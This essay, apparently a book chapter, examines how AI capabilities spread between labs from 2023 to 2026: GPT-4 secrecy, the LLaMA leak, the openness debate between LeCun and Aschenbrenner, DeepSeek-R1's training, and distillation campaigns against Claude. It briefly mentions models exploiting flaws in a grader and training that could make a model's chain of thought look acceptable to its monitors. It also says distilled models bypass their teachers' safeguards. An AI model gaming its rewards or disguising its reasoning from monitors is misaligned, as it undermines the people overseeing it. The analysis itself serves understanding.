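Cottier left out leaks and espionage because they didn't seem to have mattered for these models. But *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports a leak of another model, Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion, in 2022. The company gave users access and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. People also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several of GPT-3's developers left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021.

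Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much.

### What the delays measure

DeepMind and OpenAI withheld code, data or weights in these cases, but they published the central methods, so the copiers knew roughly what to build. Tencent still needed game records, the Leela volunteers needed computing time, the Brown students needed code that worked, and Meta needed millions of dollars and an experienced team. The delays therefore show how long it takes to carry out a known plan, but they are little evidence of how long a rival would take to think of it.

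If the methods had been secret, the delays would probably have been longer. If DeepMind had first needed six months to discover what GPT-3 demonstrated, and then the same seven months to build Gopher, it would have finished 13 months after OpenAI instead of seven. With Cottier's full range for the time to discovery, the total would be 8 to 25 months.

On the other hand, copying was faster than the public record suggests. DeepMind had Gopher for a year before publishing anything about it, and OpenAI's account gives only the number of groups that privately copied GPT-2. The delays also depend on how many people wanted a copy. Only two teams are known to have tried to replicate GPT-3 exactly, so the 23 months before OPT-175B partly reflect a lack of interest.

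Cottier was 70% confident that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models in the following years. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a better test of secrecy because OpenAI had shown what its own reasoning model could do without explaining how to train one.

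## Closed laboratories and opposite readings of the same trend, 2023–2024

OpenAI soon bore out Cottier's forecast. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, which scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, whereas GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that GPT-4 is a transformer trained on public and licensed data to predict text, then refined using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, as well as further details of its data and training method. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models, and said it would share more with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of disclosure.

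A competitor could still learn something from the report. OpenAI explained that it had trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, measured their loss (how badly they predicted text), and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It did not publish the values of a, b and c, so nobody else could reuse the curve. But rivals now knew that a developer could forecast the result of a very expensive training run before paying for it. Similar knowledge had prompted DeepMind and Google to build their own models after GPT-3.

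Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company kept the details secret mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment". In an interview with The Verge that week, he said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that it makes no sense to open-source a technology that will eventually be extremely powerful, and he expected everyone to see this within a few years. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes the interview and suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid copyright lawsuits over its training data.

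Sutskever presented the change as the correction of a mistake, but he had recommended it seven years earlier, when he told Musk that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI. He explained his view more fully in April 2023, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). He granted that openness prevents power from concentrating in a few companies, and he thought it was a great thing while models were weak, but he said it would be irresponsible above some level of capability. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. He added that current models were not that capable and that OpenAI was still in "the competitive phase", so by his own account safety was not yet the main reason for keeping GPT-4's methods secret.

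OpenAI did not return to its earlier practice. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) finds that the company's documentation of its later models is scattered across safety reports, launch posts and product pages.

### A leaked model and a leaked memo

Meta tried a compromise with its language model LLaMA. On February 24, 2023, it published the code and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, but users had already put copies on other sites. One user ran the largest version, with 65 billion parameters, on a single GPU. CyberScoop described LLaMA as the most powerful language model then available to the public. Leaks now mattered, though Cottier had left them out of his study a few months earlier.

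In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask what he had done to prevent this. Their letter, published by Senator Josh Hawley's office in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), compares the safeguards on ChatGPT and LLaMA. When asked for a note in which the sender pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA wrote it. The senators accepted that open models let outsiders find faults and may stop a few companies from dominating the field. But they pointed out that after people abuse a model, a company can correct it on its own servers but can't correct copies held by others. The misuse of LLaMA they could cite so far was minor, such as automated conversations on the dating app Tinder.

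That April, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google whom Fortune (2023) later named, had circulated a memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published the leaked text in May. Sernau's main evidence was what outsiders had done with LLaMA in about six weeks:

| Date in 2023 | Development | Training cost given |
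|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Someone runs LLaMA, slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobby computer | None |
| March 13 | Stanford releases Alpaca, a version that follows instructions | A related project needs only hours on one consumer GPU |
| March 19 | Vicuna reaches "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard | $300 |
| April 3 | In a test of Koala, users prefer it to ChatGPT or have no preference more than half the time | $100 |
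| April 15 | Open Assistant's model gets 48.3% of users' preferences against 51.7% for ChatGPT | Not given |

These projects were cheap partly because of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method of adjusting a model without retraining all of it. Much of a language model consists of large square tables of weights. A table with 4,096 rows and columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves the table unchanged and trains a correction to it, made by multiplying two narrow tables. If one is 4,096 by 8 and the other is 8 by 4,096, the user trains only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than in the full table. People can also share these corrections separately from the model and apply several to the same model.

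Sernau concluded that Google had "no secret sauce" and should release some models of its own. The memo's timeline is weaker evidence for this than it looks. LoRA adapts an existing model, and most of the projects started from one that Meta had paid to train. Vicuna's developers also used people's conversations with ChatGPT, so part of its ability came from OpenAI. The comparisons were with Bard and ChatGPT, and Sernau called Vicuna's evaluation suspect. The exception was a set of models that the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch using published methods. They beat earlier copies of GPT-3, which was almost three years old by then. The memo therefore shows how quickly people can improve a model once they have its weights, not how quickly they can match the frontier without them. Patel and Ahmad wrote that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with the memo.

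Sernau had a better argument that didn't depend on LLaMA. Google's researchers were regularly leaving for competitors, so he assumed those competitors knew everything Google knew. He thought secrecy was pointless until Google could stop its researchers from leaving.

### LeCun's and Zuckerberg's case for openness

In a March 2024 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun made staff moves part of a broader argument that began with how AI will develop. Human-level AI is "not going to be an event", he says in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, because nobody will discover a single secret and switch on a machine. He thought language models lacked essential abilities. A system would have to learn from video how the physical world works, and be able to remember, reason and plan. Researchers would need years to develop each ability and more years to make them work together,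 so he expected all this to take at least a decade and probably much longer. They would first build something about as intelligent as a cat, and learn how to control it before going further.

Fridman asked whether AI might resemble the atomic bomb, where it mattered who got it first. LeCun said no, because any breakthrough would spread very quickly, at first within industry. Once people know something is possible, he argued, they see that it is worth the investment and can reproduce it without the details. Employees also move between companies and take what they know with them. LeCun credited Silicon Valley's success to this circulation of knowledge. As an example of quick copying, he said that others had reproduced AlphaGo within three months. Equally strong programs took 7 to 14 months.

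From this he inferred that many groups will have comparable systems, and that well-behaved AIs will be able to stop the others. He described this as "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". For instance, an AI built by a foreign government to manipulate American voters would have to get past each voter's own AI assistant, which would work like a spam filter.

He concluded that models should be open. He expected people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants, and if only a few companies made them, those companies would control what everyone reads. He considered this a much bigger danger than any other. In a January interview with TIME, he compared the need for diverse assistants to the need for a diverse press. To address misuse, he proposed opening the technology as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

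LeCun's remark that breakthroughs spread first *within industry* partly explains why they still need to be published, even if they spread quickly anyway. When a researcher moves from Google to OpenAI, the knowledge they bring prevents a monopoly but doesn't help a university in Senegal. Quick leaks would inform only a small group of companies, and LeCun wanted open models so that everyone else could take part.

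Zuckerberg made the business case that July in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied the open-weight model Llama 3.1. He wrote that Meta doesn't make its money by selling access to models, and that it wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform, as it had on Apple's. He also used the incremental argument, reasoning that because AI is so competitive, releasing any one model doesn't give away a large advantage over the next best. To those who feared helping China, he replied that a model fits on a thumb drive and that most technology companies couldn't stop a foreign state from stealing one. He concluded that closed models would leave hostile governments with the best AI and deprive start-ups and universities of it.

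The argument about theft assumes that a state would get the weights anyway. If the state might fail, or need an extra year, releasing the weights spares it that risk or delay. A release also gives the weights to everyone, including people who could never have broken into Meta, rather than to the one government that stole them.

Meta has since become more selective. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when the company announced it in April 2026 (TechCentral.ie). In August Zuckerberg moved back toward openness. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he published a 6,500-word essay against leaving powerful AI to a handful of companies, released a family of small models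 called Muse Glimmer, and promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

On October 15 Meta released a model with 816 billion parameters, which the company's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as built for coding and for tasks that an AI carries out by itself. Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met its internal risk thresholds. But Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Zuckerberg's claim that a release gives little away is easiest to believe when the released model is, like this one, the company's second-best.

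LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He still thinks language models lack something essential.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, three months after LeCun's conversation with Fridman. He too described progress as steady. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he estimated that the compute used to train leading models had grown by a factor of about 3.2 a year and that better algorithms had contributed a similar gain, so that effective compute grew about tenfold each year. He wrote that individual discoveries seemed random but that the long-run trend was a straight line on a graph, which he told readers to trust.

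He expected one obstacle, which he called the data wall. Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and he thought a large public archive of the web would contain only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Without new text, a larger model trained in the same way would soon stop getting much better. He thought laboratories would probably get past the wall by having models practice on problems and learn from their attempts, much as AlphaGo had improved by playing against itself. Until recently everyone had used the same published methods, but the laboratories now kept their best ideas to themselves, so one of them might find the solution and advance while others stayed stuck. He expected open models to find it much harder to compete.

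In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner estimated that the secrets American laboratories would discover on the way to human-level AI could be as valuable as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute. By comparison, he thought export controls on chips perhaps tripled China's computing costs. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the laboratories' secrets and that some discussed them at parties. He warned that the laboratories would leak their most important breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened security.

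He proposed that laboratories begin by vetting and monitoring the few dozen people who need the details of a given breakthrough. Later, researchers would work in secure rooms, on computers cut off from the internet, and would have much less freedom to leave for another employer. He thought only the government could organize protection against a determined foreign state. As evidence that secrecy can work, he cited trading firms that keep their strategies secret even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. He also cited the decision not to publish Fermi's carbon measurement, which he believed had doomed the German bomb project.

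Aschenbrenner had little objection to the weights Meta was releasing at the time. He wrote that stealing GPT-4's weights without its recipe wouldn't help China much. He worried about methods, which were already valuable, and about the weights of later models that could do AI research themselves.

### Where they disagree

LeCun's examples of rapid spread are mostly ideas that their inventors published, including the transformer and AlphaGo. Aschenbrenner was right that labs had since become less open, as the GPT-4 report shows. But his own essay includes a result that counts against his case for secrecy. Google's small model Gemini 1.5 Flash performed at or slightly below GPT-4's level, at a price 57 to 85 times lower than GPT-4's original price. Google had therefore come close to GPT-4 within about fifteen months, although OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its methods. However, Google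 was an unusually strong rival, with its own chips and a long history of research on language models.

LeCun and Aschenbrenner both thought that employees carried ideas from one company to another. LeCun considered this healthy for the industry, while Aschenbrenner wanted to restrict it. LeCun's view that Silicon Valley succeeded because ideas moved between its companies supports part of Aschenbrenner's case. If a region is ahead because knowledge circulates inside it, people outside it get that knowledge more slowly. American companies could therefore fail to keep secrets from one another and still be well ahead of Chinese ones.

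LeCun was also talking about individual breakthroughs, while Aschenbrenner was talking about everything a laboratory knows that its rivals don't. That total depends on how long an average invention takes to reach a rival. Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress, half an order of magnitude a year, is equivalent to about six inventions a year, each worth a factor of 1.2.

| Time for an invention to reach the rival | Inventions the rival lacks | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
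|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 year | 6.3 | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 12.6 | 10 times |
| 4 years | 25 | 100 times |

If inventions leak as fast as LeCun believed AlphaGo had, secrets are worth about as much as having 30% more compute. For them to be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute, as Aschenbrenner estimated, laboratories would have to keep everything secret for two to four years, and their rivals would have to discover none of it independently. His upper figure looks too high for secrets that only save compute. A method for getting past the data wall would be different, because he thought a rival without one couldn't make a better model however many chips it bought. He therefore held the incremental view only in part, since he combined a smooth trend with one or more indispensable ideas.

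Security also slows research. Aschenbrenner thought this acceptable if American research kept 90% of its speed. At that speed, two years of work would make algorithms 7.9 times as efficient, instead of 10 times. A rival that got no leaks and worked half as fast as the unrestricted laboratories would make its algorithms 3.2 times as efficient, so the leader's would be about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's. But if keeping researchers in separate groups cut the leader's speed by half, its algorithms would also become only 3.2 times as efficient, and it would gain no advantage. Ideas often depend on one another, so a laboratory that stops its own staff from sharing them could lose much more than 10% of its speed.

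They disagreed most about how much a few months matter. Aschenbrenner expected AI to take over AI research and improve extremely fast. He argued that a lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, such as an extra six months of research on controlling the system, but that a lead of one or two months would leave none. In the earlier example of a takeoff that multiplies capability by 1,000, a two-month lead makes the leader's system 3.2 times as capable as its rival's if the takeoff lasts one year, but only 1.12 times as capable if it lasts ten years, which is closer to what LeCun expected.

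LeCun also denied that safety needs extra time. He compared AI to jet engines, which engineers made reliable over decades by improving the design, without a separate safety group. He said that a better engine is a safer one, and that the same would be true of AI. If he is right, Scott Alexander's Dr. Good has nothing to fear from close rivals. But airlines stopped flying unsafe engines because crashes were obvious and customers cared. If a flaw in an AI shows only after the system has become very capable, or harms people other than its buyers, competition will do less to remove it.

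### Whether gradual progress keeps rivals level

LeCun argued that because progress is gradual, nobody will get far ahead, but that conclusion doesn't follow. If two laboratories start level and improve smoothly, one by a factor of ten each year and the other by a factor of five, the faster one will be twice as capable after one year and 32 times as capable after five, without either making a breakthrough. If the slower one instead copies everything the leader does six months later, the leader stays 3.2 times ahead.

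LeCun's conclusion therefore rests, like Hanson's in 2008, on the premise that discoveries spread quickly. LeCun had good evidence that they do when research is published or companies recruit from one another. He had much less evidence that they would if the leaders published nothing and restricted their staff, as Aschenbrenner wanted.

Even evenly matched rivals don't always restrain each other. LeCun's example of the voter's assistant works because every message has to pass through the defender's AI before it does any harm, whereas Bostrom's engineered microorganism could harm people without passing through it. When TIME's interviewer raised the danger of misuse, LeCun cited a RAND study that found current models gave people no real help in planning a biological attack. He admitted that future systems would be "a different story", and relied on the good side staying ahead in developing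 them.

It is hard to see how open models would keep it ahead, since everyone can download them on the same day. Zuckerberg argues in his essay that governments and large institutions will have more computing power than criminals and can use the same models on a larger scale. That advantage could plausibly help against fraud or hacking by small groups, but not against a state with as many chips as its opponents. The balance that LeCun hoped for therefore depends heavily on who owns the hardware.

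## Reasoning models and learning from a rival's outputs, 2024–2026

Aschenbrenner and LeCun had disagreed about how long an important discovery could stay secret, and OpenAI soon provided a test. In September 2024 it announced o1, a model trained through practice on problems, roughly as Aschenbrenner had predicted, and kept most of the details secret. By January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched o1 in mathematics and published its own method.

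### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A language model solves hard problems more often if it writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to make o1's chains of thought more productive. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a scoring rule grades them, and the training program makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that scored well. With this training, o1 got better at correcting its mistakes, splitting difficult steps into easier ones and trying a different approach when one didn't work.

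OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high school students, the earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%, and when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, it solved 83%.

Outsiders could work out a lot from this. *o1 a technical primer*, for instance, concludes that o1 explores alternatives within its chain of thought instead of running a separate search program as AlphaGo did. But nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly how the training worked.

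OpenAI also hid the chains of thought and showed users only a summary written by the model. It said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor its models. A developer might one day read the raw text for signs that a model is manipulating its user, but this works only if training hasn't taught the model to make that text look acceptable. The competitive reason is that a rival could train its own model on the text.

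### How DeepSeek trained R1

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1*. They started from the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The training text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model could already make plausible attempts at solving problems.

DeepSeek then gave the model problems whose answers a program could check. The program compared the model's answers to mathematics problems with the known ones, and ran its code for programming problems against a set of tests. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check automatically. It also avoided using a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because models tend to exploit flaws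 in such a grader during long training runs.

The algorithm that turned rewards into adjustments to the weights is called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of how much they vary. The training program makes the text of an answer more likely if its $A$ is positive and less likely if its $A$ is negative.

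Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer is correct, it gets about +3.9, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. The practice problems therefore have to be ones the model solves some of the time.

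The usual algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model of similar size to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computation. GRPO probably wasn't indispensable, since PPO came close to it after careful tuning in DeepSeek's tests on a smaller model.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero with these rewards alone, giving it no human examples of good reasoning. In 10,400 training steps, with 32 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common.

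R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To produce R1, DeepSeek therefore went back to the pre-trained model and added four stages:

1. It trained the model on thousands of readable examples, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had prepared from R1-Zero's correct solutions.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model write many answers, kept about 600,000 correct ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained on all of them.
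4. It finished with a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers for being helpful and harmless.

These stages raised the AIME score only two points above R1-Zero's. They raised the AlpacaEval score, for which another model judges answers to ordinary requests, from 24.7% to 87.6%. R1-Zero already had most of R1's mathematical ability, and the later stages mainly made it usable as a product.

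Guo and colleagues compare R1 with the December 2024 version of o1, using OpenAI's published scores because o1 was hard to access from China. Comparing R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same pre-trained model, shows how much the reasoning training added.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
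| Codeforces (programming contest rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming but was somewhat behind in science and far behind in factual knowledge. DeepSeek had reproduced the effect of the new method, but not everything else that went into o1.

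DeepSeek put the cost of its reasoning training at $294,000, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing examples and $82,000 for R1. This excludes pre-training. DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for V3, the base model, so the reasoning training added only about 5%. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) calls the V3 figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data that, according to the agencies, DeepSeek extracted from American models.

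### What was already public

OpenAI had kept secret how it built o1, but most of the underlying ideas were public. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as an extension of the "think step by step" trick, which researchers had published in 2022. The goal was widely known too. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls combining language models with AlphaGo-style reinforcement learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories.

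In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek had already published the GRPO algorithm in *DeepSeekMath*. In that paper, GRPO raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 46.8% to 51.7%, a useful but modest gain. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a far larger model and let it write up to 65,536 tokens per answer. By then, OpenAI's announcement had shown that accuracy keeps rising with more training and longer reasoning. This was probably the most valuable thing DeepSeek could learn from the announcement, because a team that had seen a five-point gain might not otherwise have run thousands more training steps.

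Hiding o1's chains of thought couldn't prevent this kind of rediscovery. R1-Zero generated its own reasoning and learned from the attempts that reached the right answer, so DeepSeek didn't need examples from o1.

Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 in the same month as R1. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) cites Moonshot's paper as *Kimi k1.5: Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*, so it took the same general approach as R1. Because the two papers came out together, neither team could have learned the method from the other's paper. This is better evidence of parallel discovery than Cottier found for GPT-3, but the discoveries weren't independent of OpenAI, because both companies had four months to study the o1 announcement. How long they would have taken without it is unknown.

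The four months also understate how long OpenAI alone had the method, since it must have developed o1 before announcing it. They still fit Clancy's finding that rediscovery is likely when researchers can see in advance that an idea will matter.

The case doesn't perfectly fit step 5 of the incremental argument, which is that one secret is worth little and lasts only briefly. This secret lasted only briefly, but it was worth a lot in mathematics. V3's AIME score doubled when DeepSeek added reasoning training, and a rival could hardly have achieved the same gain by spending 20% more on pre-training. Even a large discovery can be hard to keep secret if several capable teams are already looking for it and have base models good enough to use it.

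### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation is another way to catch up. In its original sense, from 2015, one model learned to match the probabilities that another assigned to each possible output. Most companies don't show these probabilities to customers. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term now usually refers to a simpler method, in which a developer sends questions to a stronger model (the teacher), saves its answers, and trains a weaker model (the student) to predict them. The developer can discard wrong or badly written answers before training.

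DeepSeek did this openly with its own model. It used the 800,000 examples from the third stage of R1's training to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. The resulting models reasoned better than the versions Alibaba and Meta had prepared for users. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of about 4.3 billion. V3's pre-training had used about 3,400 times as many tokens.

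The student needs so little data because it already has most of the necessary knowledge and because the teacher has already found which kinds of reasoning work. R1-Zero had to generate millions of attempts to find them, whereas the student is trained only on successful ones. The chain of thought is so valuable because it contains that reasoning. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 12, the number alone teaches a student little, but several thousand tokens of correct reasoning show it how to get there.

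Distillation doesn't give the student's developer the teacher's weights, training code or practice problems. A student that only imitates its teacher also has no obvious way to become better than it. But the developer can use reinforcement learning after distillation, and can also use a teacher at that stage to write new problems or grade the student's answers.

The student model doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the company's own experiments, distilling a frontier model could help a student develop dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the examples contained little about those subjects. General reasoning ability helps with nearly everything, so a company can't prevent this just by training its model to refuse dangerous questions.

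### The accusations

According to Anthropic, OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo on the subject to a House committee. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs systematically. Bouchard's *AI Distillation Explained* adds that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "free-riding" in the memo, and that Google described a campaign of 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models. Google and Anthropic published their accounts within eleven days of OpenAI's memo.

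Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Much larger figures followed in September. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three companies had gone through resellers. Anthropic said it had traced some of the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

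| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Not given |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million (May to July) |

Not all of this traffic is equally useful for training. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers and keeping copies. Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant in its AI research. But the figures include only traffic that Anthropic detected.

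In the R1 paper, DeepSeek addresses part of OpenAI's charge. Guo and colleagues write that they pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and didn't deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the last phase of pre-training. They concede that some of the web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. They write that the reasoning examples later used to train R1 came from DeepSeek's own models.

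The Chinese government has warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Fudan University published a memo that interprets American policy as an effort to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects to blaming a whole country for what Anthropic had by then alleged about three companies, though Anthropic has since accused seven. Its writer had visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories.

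### How much of the catching up distillation explains

The three agencies make the strongest claim, calling distillation the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop their models. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with these companies and argues that their progress is not evidence against export controls.

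Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks distillation matters less. According to a reader's summary on Interconnects, he believes that distillation has had a real but mixed effect on Chinese laboratories, that DeepSeek hardly used it, and that restricting chips would achieve more than policing what models write. This view was reasonable given the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek, but it is harder to defend given the 12 million in two weeks that Anthropic reported later.

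For the original R1, most of the evidence favors Lambert. The agencies say DeepSeek took data for R1 and V3 from twelve American models, but at least eight of them, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1 and could have contributed only to later versions. GPT-4o, another of the twelve, was available in time, but it solved about a tenth of the AIME problems, so copying its answers can't explain a score of 80%. The list doesn't include o1. DeepSeek might still have learned from o1's answers without leaving a trace, but the climb from 15.6% to 77.9% during R1-Zero's training is what one would expect if the published method works.

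Distillation is a more plausible explanation for the models of 2026. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train three successive versions of Qwen, and the agencies say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 for its Kimi K3. These companies went to considerable trouble to get the data, so they presumably found it useful, but it is unclear how useful. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic quantified the role of distillation in Chinese AI as a whole. To measure distillation's effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers.

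American companies learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start its post-training. This was legal because Moonshot had released Kimi's weights. If Kimi had learned some of its skills from Claude, those skills reached Thinking Machines without it needing access to Claude. This is another example of Cottier's diffusion cascade.

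### A secret idea and a product on sale

R1 and the distillation campaigns are evidence for different claims, though they are often cited together as proof that nobody can keep a lead in AI. DeepSeek's rediscovery shows that OpenAI couldn't keep an idea secret for long once rivals knew that it worked. Distillation shows that when a company sells access to its model, rivals can copy some of the model's capability even if they never learn how the company trained it.

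Distillation gives little support to the incremental view, because it works just as well when the teacher model's ability comes from a breakthrough. If one laboratory made a discovery that nobody else understood and sold the resulting model, rivals could still copy some of what the model does.

Distillation can also be much faster than rediscovery. In July 2026, Anthropic observed DeepSeek collecting exchanges at a rate of about 860,000 a day, slightly more than the number of examples it had used to train its six small models. At its peak of nearly 3 million a day, Alibaba collected as many in less than seven hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

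But a distiller depends on its teacher, and a leader can make it wait. Suppose a rival would need $T_r$ months to rediscover a method, or $T_d$ months to distill the model after it goes on sale, and the leader first uses the model only internally for H months. The leader's advantage in the skills that distillation can copy then lasts for

$$\min(T_r,\ H + T_d)$$

If a rival needs 12 months to rediscover a method but only two to distill the model once it is on sale, a leader that sells at once keeps its advantage for two months, and one that waits six months keeps it for eight. Waiting longer than ten months adds nothing, because the rival would rediscover the method before it could finish distilling the model. If rediscovery takes only four months, as it did after the o1 announcement, waiting adds at most two months. To prolong its advantage, a leader therefore has to both keep its methods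 secret and restrict access to the model, since the rival can catch up by whichever route is faster.

### Attempts to stop distillation

Companies have tried to make their models' answers harder to collect or less useful for training. Like OpenAI, Anthropic limits access to Claude's raw reasoning, but Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover some of it. Anthropic also looks for unusual usage patterns, checks the identity of some customers more strictly and shares information about suspicious accounts with other companies. The agencies recommend similar steps, and suggest that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. But an honest customer mistaken for a distiller would then get worse answers without knowing it.

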